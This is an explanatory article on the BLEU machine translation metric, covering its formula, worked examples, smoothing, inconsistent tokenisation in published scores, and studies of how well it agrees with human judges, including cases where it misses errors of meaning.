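# BLEU as an evaluation metric and as a training reward

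## What is BLEU, and how is a score worked out?

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is a method for scoring machine translations automatically. A program compares a candidate, the machine translation being tested, with one or more references, usually human translations of the same source. The more short runs of words the candidate shares with the references, the higher the score. The score runs from 0 to 1, but researchers usually multiply it by 100 and speak of points. Four researchers at IBM devised BLEU in 2001, and it became the standard measure in machine translation research. Researchers also use it as a reward, the number that a model learns to increase during training. Learned metrics, which are neural networks that predict human quality ratings, now compete with BLEU in both roles.

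BLEU was meant to save time. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues observed in *BLEU*, their 2002 conference paper, that a human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes had helped. Human ratings also had to be redone for each new version of a system. In *Bleu*, the 2001 IBM report that preceded the paper, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues pointed out that reference translations are a one-time expense, because they can be reused, and that each evaluation afterwards takes seconds. The word "understudy" in the name reflects the plan for the score to stand in for skilled judges whenever developers wanted a quick answer.

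### What human judges measure, and how to compare a metric with them

People who rate translations usually look at adequacy and fluency. Adequacy is how much of the source's meaning a translation conveys. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is, regardless of its meaning. If the meeting in the source is on Monday, the translation "The meeting is on Tuesday" is fully fluent but has low adequacy because it gives the wrong day.

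To check a metric, researchers compute the correlation between its scores and the judges' ratings. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the two sets of numbers come to a straight line, from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Spearman's coefficient does the same for the rank order alone. A third measure, Kendall's tau, works on pairs of translations:

tau = (pairs in the judges' order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

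If a metric orders 60 of 100 pairs the same way the judges did and reverses the other 40, tau is 0.20.

A metric can agree with human judges at two levels. System-level agreement is how closely its ranking of whole systems, by their average scores over a test set, matches the judges' ranking. Segment-level agreement is how closely its ranking of individual translations, usually of one sentence, matches theirs. A metric can do well on the first and badly on the second, because errors in scoring single sentences tend to cancel out over hundreds of them. Papineni and colleagues aimed only at the system level. They gave the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" where all the references have "economy of East Asia". The system loses heavily on the longer word runs even though its phrase is good, but they argued that over a whole test set this problem affects every system about equally.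 In their first test, on five systems, BLEU's correlation with one group of judges was 0.99.

### The formula

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "the military always" is a 3-gram. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A bad candidate can easily get a high plain precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate that repeats "the" seven times, with the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". Every word of the candidate occurs in a reference, so its plain precision is 7/7.

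BLEU corrects for this by clipping the counts. The candidate gets credit for an n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the single reference that contains it most often. The first reference contains "the" twice and the second contains it once, so the cap is 2 (the counts are not added together) and the modified precision is 2/7. For 2-grams, the modified precision is 0 because neither reference contains "the the".

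Clipping matters little on real output. In *BLEU Deconstructed*, Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) removed the parts of the formula one at a time and measured segment-level agreement on 10,278 sentence pairs. Removing clipping lowered tau from 0.2116 to 0.2102. Translation systems seldom repeat a word seven times, and when one does, the longer n-grams already fail to match.

For a test set of many sentences, the program pools the counts before it divides:

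pₙ = (clipped n-gram matches in all candidate sentences) / (n-grams in all candidate sentences)

This differs from averaging the sentences' precisions, because longer sentences count for more. If 15 of 30 words match in one sentence and all 5 match in another, the average of the two precisions is 0.75, but the pooled precision is 20/35, or 0.57. Pooling also means that one broken sentence can lower the whole score a lot. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) replaced the last sentence of a strong Japanese–English system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. The score of the whole test set fell from 25.5 to 18.7.

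BLEU normally uses n-grams of one to four words, so it has four precisions to combine. Precision falls quickly as n grows, so the 1-gram figure would dominate an ordinary average. Papineni and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four precisions multiplied together. Halving any one of the four then lowers the score by about 16%. They stopped at four words because that gave the best correlation with the ratings of their English-speaking judges, although stopping at three or five did about as well.

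BLEU's creators expected matches of single words to reflect adequacy and matches of longer runs to reflect fluency. Lin and Och (2004), in *ORANGE*, found roughly this pattern among eight Chinese–English systems. BLEU computed on single words alone had a correlation of 0.86 with adequacy and 0.81 with fluency. With runs of up to twelve words, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.87. The sample is small and the differences in the fluency correlations are within the margin of error, but the drop in correlation with adequacy is large.

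A system scored on precision alone can do well by writing very little. For example, the candidate "of the" has perfect 1-gram and 2-gram precision against any reference that contains that phrase. The usual remedy is recall, the share of the reference's words that the candidate reproduces. Papineni and colleagues rejected recall because they wanted to use several references, each with its own choice of words. With the references "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the bad translation "I always invariably perpetually do" contains all five distinct words, so it has higher recall than the perfect translation "I always do", which contains only three.

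Instead they multiplied the score by a brevity penalty (BP), a factor that lowers the score of output shorter than the references:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the total length of the candidate text. To get r, the program finds the reference closest in length to each candidate sentence and adds up the lengths of those references. Output 10% shorter than r keeps 89% of its score, and output half as long as r keeps 37%. The penalty is calculated once for the whole test set, so a wordy sentence can make up for a terse one elsewhere. Output that is too long needs no separate penalty, since the extra words already lower the precisions.

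The full formula is then:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The argument for leaving recall out of BLEU depends on having several references, and much later research has had only one. With one reference, Song and colleagues found that recall did better than BLEU on single sentences. A variant that averaged the recall of 1-grams to 4-grams, with no brevity penalty, reached a tau of 0.2462, against 0.2116 for standard BLEU, and recall of single words alone reached 0.2726. The choice made almost no difference for ranking whole systems, where the average Spearman correlation was 0.7928 with recall and 0.7955 with BLEU.

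### A worked example

Papineni and colleagues illustrated the method with a Chinese sentence, three reference translations and two candidates. Their Candidate 1 and the references are:

- **Candidate 1:** "It is a guide to action which ensures" (words 1 to 8) "that the military always obeys the commands of the party" (words 9 to 18).
- **Reference 1:** "It is a guide to action that ensures" (words 1 to 8) "that the military will forever heed Party commands" (words 9 to 16).
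- **Reference 2:** "It is the guiding principle which guarantees the military" (words 1 to 9) "forces always being under the command of the Party" (words 10 to 18).
- **Reference 3:** "It is the practical guide for the army" (words 1 to 8) "always to heed the directions of the party" (words 9 to 16).

Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the counts for Candidate 1 come out as follows.

| n | n-grams in the candidate | Those found in a reference | Modified precision |
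|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 (every word except "obeys") | 17/18 = 0.944 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 ("it is", "is a", "a guide", "guide to", "to action", "ensures that", "that the", "the military", "of the", "the party") | 10/17 = 0.588 |
| 3 | 16 | 7 ("it is a", "is a guide", "a guide to", "guide to action", "ensures that the", "that the military", "of the party") | 7/16 = 0.438 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 ("it is a guide", "is a guide to", "a guide to action", "ensures that the military") | 4/15 = 0.267 |

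The product of the four precisions is 0.0648, and its fourth root is 0.50. The candidate and the closest reference, Reference 2, both have 18 words, so the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU is about 0.50. Candidate 2, a garbled sentence about troops "hearing the activity guidebook", has a precision of 8/14 on single words and 1/13 on 2-grams. It shares no 3-gram with any reference, so its score is 0.

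BLEU counts only exact matches, so a small difference in wording can change the score. Candidate 1 has "the commands of the party" and Reference 2 has "the command of the Party". If the candidate had used the singular, two more n-grams of each length from 2 to 4 would have matched, and the score would have been 0.62 instead of 0.50.

The number of references matters at least as much. Candidate 1 scores 0.42 against Reference 1 alone. Scores on whole test sets also rise with more references, because each one adds another chance to match. Papineni and colleagues found that a human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two on about 500 sentences of news. A score therefore has no fixed meaning such as "35% correct", and even an excellent translator will not come near 1. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) reports a later case from WMT, the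 Conference on Machine Translation, which compares systems in yearly shared tasks. One English–Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

The documentation for sacreBLEU, Post's scoring program, gives an example from a 2017 English–German test set with a single reference. The precisions are 54.4% for single words, 26.6% for 2-grams, 14.9% for 3-grams and 8.7% for 4-grams. The brevity penalty is 1, and the score is 20.8.

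### Single sentences and smoothing

Against Reference 2 alone, Candidate 1 has no matching 4-gram. BLEU multiplies the n-gram precisions together, so a single zero would give this good translation a score of 0, the same as gibberish. Papineni and colleagues knew about the problem but were not concerned, because a test set of reasonable size will almost always contain a matching 4-gram. Single sentences very often have none, and the unsmoothed formula then gives the same score to translations of very different quality.

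The standard fix is smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small value. Lin and Och added one to the matches and one to the total for every n above 1, which gives Candidate 1 a score of 0.18 against Reference 2 instead of 0. The scoring software of NIST, the US standards institute, changes the first zero count to 1/2, the next to 1/4 and so on, which gives 0.13 for the same sentence and reference. Because smoothed BLEU has several variants, anyone who quotes a sentence score has to say which one they used.

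In *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, Chen and Cherry (2014) tested seven smoothing methods against human judgements from WMT. For translation into English, Kendall's tau was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. This means BLEU ranked pairs of translations as the judges did in 58% of cases without smoothing and about 62% with it. The best method gave smaller substitute counts to shorter sentences and then averaged the counts for neighbouring values of n. The gap between the best and worst methods was far smaller than the gain from using any of them. Even with smoothing, agreement was not much above the 50% expected by chance. Training a model with BLEU as its reward usually requires a score for each sentence, so the smoothed version is the relevant one for that purpose.

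A researcher can also rate a system by averaging its sentence scores instead of pooling the counts. Chen and Cherry tried this, giving longer sentences more weight. The Pearson correlation with human judgements rose from 0.720 to at most 0.766, and the rank correlation did not change. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) reported a much larger gain from a plain average, from 0.425 to 0.776 on one set of 2023 WMT ratings, and urged researchers to stop pooling altogether.

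Cavalin and colleagues' low figure for pooled BLEU seems more likely to come from an error in the computation than from a flaw in pooling. They also computed pooled BLEU on 1,000 random resamples of each test set and averaged the results. That average should be close to the ordinary pooled score, since both apply the same formula to much the same sentences. But across 492 system outputs, the mean was 0.43, against 0.29 for ordinary pooling, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.53. They also noticed that a pooled score for a whole test set behaved like the score of a single sentence, which is what would happen if the software had read only one sentence per test set.

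### Why published scores are often not comparable

Before a program can count n-grams, it has to split the text into units, which is called tokenisation. For the same Candidate 1, Song and colleagues counted the full stop as a word, so their 1-gram precision was 18/19 instead of the original paper's 17/18. This adds a match at every n-gram length, because two of the references also end in "of the party" and a full stop, and it raises the sentence's score from 0.50 to 0.54.

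Such differences are common in published papers. Post scored the same translations from one commercial system, in twelve language directions, under several tokenisation schemes then in common use. The scores differed by about 1 point on average, and by 1.8 points for German–English, which is larger than the gain many papers present as evidence of an improvement. Ignoring capital letters raised the German–English score from 33.0 to 34.2. Some research pipelines also replaced rare words with a placeholder. If a researcher accidentally did the same to the references, the placeholders would match one another. Post found that this would raise the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4 without any change in the translation.

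Marie and colleagues ran a similar test on two systems from the 2020 WMT competition, applying each step to both the output and the references.

| Processing before scoring | Japanese–English system | Chinese–English system |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain text) | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| All lower case | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Tokenised | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Tokenised, punctuation standardised | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| The same, with finer splitting | 27.8 | 39.5 |

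The translations behind each column are identical. A reader who found 36.6 in one paper and 39.5 in another would conclude that the second system was clearly better.

Tokenisation can affect the score much more outside ordinary prose. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) demonstrates this with glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "HAMBURG1\*". One gloss sequence scored 25.61 with the usual tokeniser and 10.18 without it, because the tokeniser had split off the asterisks, which then counted as matching words.

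Even the test set can be ambiguous. Post noted that the popular 2014 English–German set has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and that many researchers did not know this or did not state which they had used. Post also tried to work out how seven influential papers had computed their scores and could not tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

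Post wrote SacreBLEU to take the choice away from the user. It downloads the references itself, accepts only untokenised output, and applies the same tokenisation as WMT. It also prints a signature, a short string that lists the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the tokeniser, the smoothing method and the software version. Two scores on the same test set are comparable if they have the same signature.

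Researchers were slow to adopt sacreBLEU. Marie and colleagues read 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020. Nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 compared new results with scores copied from earlier papers, often without using sacreBLEU. When researchers have only a copied score and not the earlier system's output, they also can't test whether the difference is statistically significant. Reporting had improved somewhat by 2020–2023. Cavalin and colleagues found references to sacreBLEU in 183 of 341 papers that used BLEU, but in 122 they could not establish how the score had been computed.

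### How widely researchers still use it

BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers that Marie and colleagues read, and 74.3% used it with no other metric and no human evaluation of overall quality. In the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, most with evidence of better agreement with human judges. 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the main conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them.

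The newest count, by Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, is lower. They used language models to extract evaluation methods from papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the papers on machine translation, and in 87.4% of those only on translation. It was the most common metric throughout, with the learned metric COMET second from 2022 onwards. Some of the apparent fall from 98.8% may come from a difference in method, since Marie and colleagues selected papers by title and read them by hand.

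Human evaluation, which BLEU was meant to replace between proper tests, has become uncommon in translation research. *Pearmut* (2026) surveyed 108 translation papers from three large conferences in 2025. People rated the translations in 26 papers, 27 did not need human evaluation, and the other 55 needed it but did not include it.

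## How closely does BLEU agree with human judges of translation?

BLEU usually ranks two systems in the same order as human judges when one is much better than the other, and it tracks successive versions of a single system fairly well. It does much worse on systems that are close in quality or that work in different ways, and it is a weak guide to the quality of single sentences. Three quarters of the papers that Marie and colleagues read relied on BLEU alone, so those papers' conclusions hold only if human judges would have ranked the systems in the same order.

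### The early evidence for BLEU

Papineni and colleagues drew 50 Chinese sentences at random from their test set of about 500. Three commercial programs and two people translated each sentence into English, which gave 250 pairs of source and translation. One of the people was a native English speaker, and the other was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English. Twenty judges, none of them a professional translator, rated the translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Ten were native English speakers who judged only how readable and fluent the English was. The other ten were native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for several years.

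On the full test set, with two references, the three programs had BLEU scores of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the two human translators had scores of 0.19 and 0.26. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English-speaking judges, who rated only fluency, and 0.96 for the bilingual judges, who could also check the meaning. The bilingual judges saw no significant difference between the two human translators, whose BLEU scores were far apart.

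The spacing of the systems made a high correlation easy to get. Pearson's coefficient depends mostly on the points furthest from the average, and here the gap between the best program and the weaker human was two and a half times the range of the programs' scores. A metric that gave every person 1 and every program 0 would have a correlation of 0.95 with these five BLEU scores without distinguishing between the programs. With only five points, the margin of error is also wide, and the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.997 around 0.96. Still, BLEU put the two closest programs in the same order as the judges, who rated them only 0.11 apart.

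In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) added three more source languages, all translated into English. The French and Spanish figures below come from Papineni's *Machine Translation Evaluation*.

| Source language | Systems | Of these, human | References | Correlation with judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.99 (English speakers), 0.96 (bilingual) |
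| Arabic | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| French | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 (adequacy), 0.99 (fluency) |
| Spanish | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 (adequacy), 0.96 (fluency) |

The result held across very different languages and with a single reference, but every row again mixes people with programs. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, checked the two groups separately for NIST. Among machine systems, the correlations were above 0.90 in every comparison except the fluency of translations from Japanese, where the systems were very close in quality. Among seven professional translators from Chinese, the correlation was much lower, even though the judges' ratings of them varied about as much as the ratings of the programs. BLEU was poor at ranking the professionals against one another, though it put them above the programs. However, *The limits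 of n-gram translation evaluation metrics* (2003) reports that some machine translations of the Bible and *Tom Sawyer* into German outscored professional ones.

The strongest early support came from Microsoft. Coughlin (2003), in *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality*, compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations, most of them on 250 sentences with one reference. Each pair of evaluations covered two systems translating the same sentences. BLEU gave the higher score to the system the raters preferred in 59 of 62 pairs, and in two of the other three, the raters' average scores for the two systems differed by less than 0.01. Across all 124 evaluations, which did not all use the same sentences, the correlation between BLEU and the human scores was only 0.81. BLEU was therefore better at comparing two systems on the same text than at giving scores that could be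 compared across texts.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, nearly all the text came from computer manuals and support documents, where editors enforce a consistent vocabulary, so a good translation has few ways to differ from the reference. On Canadian parliamentary debates the correlation was −0.13, though over only eight evaluations. Second, the raters saw the same reference that BLEU used, without any context, and were not experts in the subject. Of the English–Spanish translations that averaged the maximum rating of 4, 69% were identical to the reference. Coughlin suspected that the raters were largely matching strings of words, like "expensive, slow versions of BLEU". If so, some of the agreement came from the raters' method and not from BLEU's ability to detect quality.

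### The 2005 NIST evaluation

In the 2005 round of NIST's yearly evaluation, the Arabic–English entry that human judges ranked first out of seven came sixth by BLEU. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, compared BLEU with the judges' scores with and without this entry. They used R², the square of Pearson's coefficient, which is the share of the variation in the judges' scores that a straight-line relation with BLEU accounts for. Removing the entry raised R² from 0.14 to 0.87 for adequacy and from 0.002 to 0.742 for fluency.

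This entry was not fully automatic. English speakers who did not work from the Arabic chose among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six entries were statistical systems that translated phrase by phrase. They had learned from the same collection of translations, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU. A researcher who only wants to compare such systems could reasonably leave the edited entry out. But BLEU is meant to measure how close a text is to a professional translation, and here it ranked the text that people had improved below five of the six automatic translations.

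Callison-Burch and colleagues then tested translations made without any human help. They compared Systran, a commercial program built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French–English text from the European Parliament. They trained one statistical system on the full collection of about 15 million words per language and weakened the other by training it on 1/64 of the data, which left its BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system. Systran's ratings were far higher than its BLEU score would predict.

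This comparison has a weakness too, because the statistical systems had learned from parliamentary text and Systran had not. They could pick up the usual phrases of that text and match more of the reference, so the gap could come from familiarity with the subject as much as from the way the systems work. In either case, BLEU gave the wrong impression of their quality. According to *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, a survey of 37 studies, Akiba, Sumita and colleagues had already found in *Experimental comparison of MT evaluation methods* (2003) that BLEU correlated significantly with human judgments only among systems of similar types.

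### Reiter's review of published correlations

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers, found by searching titles in the main archive of language-processing papers. The review covers translation and other tasks, and excludes comparisons of fewer than five systems or texts. It grades a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as low. Reiter took this grading from medicine, where a German institute uses similar limits to decide whether a laboratory measurement can replace a direct measure of a patient's health.

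Most of BLEU's correlations with human judgments were medium or high for whole translation systems, but they were poor for individual texts. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU as a quick check during development, but not as a paper's main proof that a new method works. One reason is that results varied widely between very similar tests. Each figure below is BLEU's correlation with human rankings of news translations at one year's WMT competition.

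| Year | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

BLEU's formula hardly changed in those years, but the translation systems it scored changed considerably. Until about 2012 the competition included strong rule-based systems, which BLEU tends to score low, and this may explain many of the low correlations. WMT also switched from Spearman's coefficient to Pearson's in 2014, so the later rows are not fully comparable with the earlier ones.

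The review's title search misses papers that report a correlation but don't mention it in their titles. Reiter could not test whether BLEU is biased against certain kinds of system, because many papers did not state which kinds they compared. In every study the judges worked in an artificial setting, so the correlations do not show whether a translation with a higher BLEU score is more useful to the people who need it.

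### How one bad system can raise a correlation

A correlation also depends on which systems happen to be in the comparison. Take six invented systems, A to F.

| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 33 |
| B | 73 | 30 |
| C | 72 | 32 |
| D | 71 | 34 |
| E | 70 | 31 |
| F | 40 | 15 |

BLEU ranks A to E no better than chance. It orders five of the ten pairs correctly, and Pearson's correlation is exactly 0. Adding F raises the correlation to 0.97, although the only new information is that F is terrible. Spearman's coefficient, which uses ranks, rises only from 0 to 0.43. An outlier can also lower the correlation. If F had a BLEU score of 45 instead of 15, Pearson's correlation would be −0.96. The edited entry in the 2005 evaluation also lowered the correlation.

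Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for such systems in the 2019 WMT competition, where people had rated translations from 0 to 100. They could not use the ordinary standard deviation to find outliers, because the outliers themselves inflate it. Instead they used the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

Here s stands for the systems' human ratings. The factor of 1.483 makes the result comparable to a standard deviation. A system counts as an outlier if its rating is more than 2.5 MADs from the median. In the invented example, the MAD is 2.2 and F's rating is 14 MADs below the median.

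Twelve of the 18 language pairs had outliers. Without them, BLEU's correlation with the ratings fell in ten pairs and rose in two. These are five of the twelve:

| Language pair | Systems | Outliers | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Chinese–English | 15 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
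| Gujarati–English | 11 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

In the Gujarati case, the outlier was a bad system that most metrics had scored too high. Removing it hid that error, so Mathur and colleagues advised against reporting only the correlation without outliers. The effect of removing outliers also depends on which implementation of BLEU is used. With a second implementation, the correlation for the same English–German systems fell from 0.92 to 0.42.

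The outliers had hidden a real weakness, but even without them the correlation stayed above 0.70, Reiter's lower limit for a medium correlation, in eleven of the twelve language pairs. The next year's results were similar. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) averaged WMT's published 2020 correlations over all language pairs and found 0.84 for BLEU, or 0.74 without outliers.

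### How large a BLEU difference has to be

Researchers usually want to know whether a new system is better than an old one, and seldom need a correlation over a dozen systems. Mathur and colleagues therefore compared the difference in BLEU with the judges' verdict for all 1,362 pairs of systems in the 2019 data. They checked whether each difference in BLEU was significant with a bootstrap test, which resamples the test sentences many times to see whether one system keeps its lead. When the difference in BLEU was not significant, the judges still preferred one system in about half the pairs. When one system had a significant BLEU lead of up to 3 points, the judges saw no significant difference in more than half the pairs. Even when the lead was 3 to 5 points, they saw no significant difference in about a quarter.

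These proportions depend partly on the number of human ratings. "No significant difference" can mean that two systems are equally good, or that there were too few ratings to separate them. Kocmi and colleagues, at Microsoft, avoided the problem with a simpler statistic, which they called accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs in which BLEU and the judges favour the same system) / all pairs

The data covered 3,344 pairs of systems, 101 languages and 2.3 million ratings. The judges were paid bilingual speakers who compared each translation with the source. They never saw a reference, so they could not simply match words against it, as Coughlin suspected earlier raters had done. BLEU ranked the two systems in the same order as the judges in 74.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Its accuracy rose to 88.2% for the 1,717 pairs in which the judges' preference was statistically significant.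 In the 203 significant pairs that BLEU got wrong, it scored the worse system higher by a median of 1.3 points, a difference that many papers would report as an improvement.

A bootstrap test helps somewhat. When Kocmi and colleagues kept only the pairs with a significant BLEU difference, accuracy over all pairs rose from 74.6% to 83.4%. But the test also rejected 378 pairs in which the judges saw a significant difference, 27% of all the pairs it rejected.

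In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) extended the collection to 6,530 pairs and estimated how large a BLEU lead must be to reach a given accuracy. They sorted the pairs by lead, measured accuracy in groups of 300 with similar leads, and fitted a smooth curve to the results.

| BLEU lead (points) | Estimated agreement with judges |
|---|---|
| 0.78 | 60% |
| 1.39 | 70% |
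| 2.34 | 80% |
| 3.35 | 85% |
| No lead is large enough | 90% |

A lead of 1.39 points is smaller than the 1.8-point difference Post found between tokenisation schemes for German–English. Even the 70% in the table does not apply to comparisons between papers that split words differently. The figures are averages over many languages and kinds of text, and any one comparison can differ greatly from them.

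### When BLEU works well and when it does not

BLEU's agreement with human judges depends most on whether the two systems being compared are related. In the 2024 data, when one system was an improved version of the other, judges preferred the system with a 2-point BLEU lead about 90% of the time. When different teams had built the two systems, judges preferred the one with that lead about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

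BLEU agrees with human judges more closely when it compares two versions of one system than when it compares unrelated systems, probably because two versions of one system tend to choose the same synonyms and word order. Where those choices differ from the reference, both versions lose the same points, which cancel out when their scores are compared. Unrelated systems differ from the reference in different places. If one of them often uses good wording that the reference translator would not have chosen, it loses points throughout the test set.

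Some of BLEU's success with related systems may come from how those systems were selected. In the 2021 study, BLEU's accuracy was 99.4% on 161 pairs of successive Microsoft models and 90.7% on 246 pairs that compared a Microsoft model with another company's. But Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new models to send to the judges. The judges never saw a new model with a lower BLEU score, even if they would have preferred it, so the data could hardly include cases where BLEU wrongly favored the older model. Kocmi and colleagues took the high figure as indirect evidence that using BLEU had led them to reject better models. They also noted that models that had passed the BLEU check might be easier for any metric to tell apart. The 2024 data include the earlier collection, so the same selection may have raised the figure of 90%.

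Large test sets help because they average out random errors. Papineni and colleagues divided their 500 sentences into 20 blocks of 25. The two closest programs differed by only 0.009 in average score, while scores varied between blocks with a standard deviation of 0.020 to 0.025. Their paired test gave t = 3.4 over the 20 blocks, so the average lead was 3.4/√20, or 0.76, standard deviations of the difference in a single block. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a test on 25 sentences would have reversed the order about one time in five. Over all 500 sentences, a reversal would have been very unlikely. Averaging can't remove a consistent bias, though, and BLEU undervalued Systran even on a test of 2,000 sentences.

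Coughlin found a correlation of 0.993 between BLEU and human judgments for groups of more than 500 sentences. The correlation was high partly because the groups were large, but also because Coughlin had grouped the sentences by the share of their words that matched the reference, which is itself a part of BLEU. The resulting groups differed widely in quality, which made it easier for BLEU and human judges to agree.

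BLEU agrees less closely with human judges on single sentences, where its errors can't average out. Based on Chen and Cherry's figures, BLEU with smoothing puts about 62% of translation pairs in the same order as human judges do. Reiter found poor agreement for individual texts across many studies. BLEU's creators meant it only for comparing whole systems and did not expect it to do better on single sentences. The next section explains why a sentence can keep a good score after a serious error in meaning.

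Comparing the best systems is difficult for a related reason, which is that they are often close in quality. The organisers of the 2019 WMT metrics task reported that in seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation between metrics and human judges shrank as they narrowed the comparison to the top systems, falling to around zero or below when only the best four were left. Mathur and colleagues doubted that this was because metrics fail on high-quality translation. As the field narrowed, the correlation rose for English–Chinese, where the best systems were close to human quality, and fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best were far from it.

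They also found that correlations over four systems are extremely unstable. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with the judges was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, even though the two groups share three systems. Four systems of similar quality are too few to test a metric, so the data cannot show whether BLEU fails because the translations are good or only because the systems are close in quality.

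The systems being compared are now usually similar in quality. In the 2024 study, BLEU's accuracy was 73.9% for pairs of systems from 2019 to 2021 and 61.3% for pairs from 2022 and 2023. The accuracy of every other metric in the study also fell. Kocmi and colleagues gave three possible reasons: newer systems are closer together in quality, the newer test sets cover more kinds of text, and the human rating procedure had changed. Almost none of their systems used large language models, so the figures may not hold for systems in use today. The organisers of the 2025 WMT competition based their provisional ranking on learned metrics and ratings by language models rather than BLEU. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) described BLEU's correlation with human judgement as repeatedly poor and stated that the results of human evaluation would replace the automatic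 ranking.

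## Why does matching words miss errors of meaning?

BLEU compares strings of letters. Nothing in its formula represents what a word means or how much the sentence depends on it. Suppose a medicine leaflet has the reference "the patient must not take the tablets with milk", and two systems translate the same source sentence:

- **Candidate A:** "the patient must take the tablets with milk"
- **Candidate B:** "patients should not swallow these pills with milk"

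A tells the patient to do what the leaflet forbids. B gives the right warning in other words.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-grams matched | 8/8 | 3/8 |
| 2-grams matched | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| 3-grams matched | 4/6 | 0/6 |
| 4-grams matched | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0 |
| BLEU with add-one smoothing | 0.66 | 0.19 |

Both candidates have eight words and the reference has nine, so both get the same brevity penalty, e^(1 − 9/8). Smoothing raises the score of B, the safe translation, above zero, but the dangerous translation still scores more than three times as high.

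### All words count alike

Candidate A omits "not" from the reference "the patient must not take the tablets with milk". All its remaining words match, and only the n-grams that span the gap fail to match, so it scores 0.61. Dropping the second "the" instead gives "the patient must not take tablets with milk", which is a perfectly good translation and also scores 0.61. The position of a missing word affects the score, but its meaning does not. A gap in the middle of a sentence breaks up to three of the candidate's 4-grams, while a word missing from either end breaks none. "The patient must not take the tablets", which leaves "with milk" off the end, scores 0.75 even though it bans the medicine altogether.

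Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, cite an Arabic tweet containing the curse "may God not forgive you", which Twitter translated as "may God forgive you". They also altered 100 restaurant reviews by hand. Changing "the best" to "the worst" in a pizza review gave a BLEU score of 0.73, while a harmless slip in the same review ("thin layer pizza" for "thin crusted pizza") gave 0.76. Across all the reviews, changes that reversed the opinion and changes that preserved it had average scores within 0.03 of each other.

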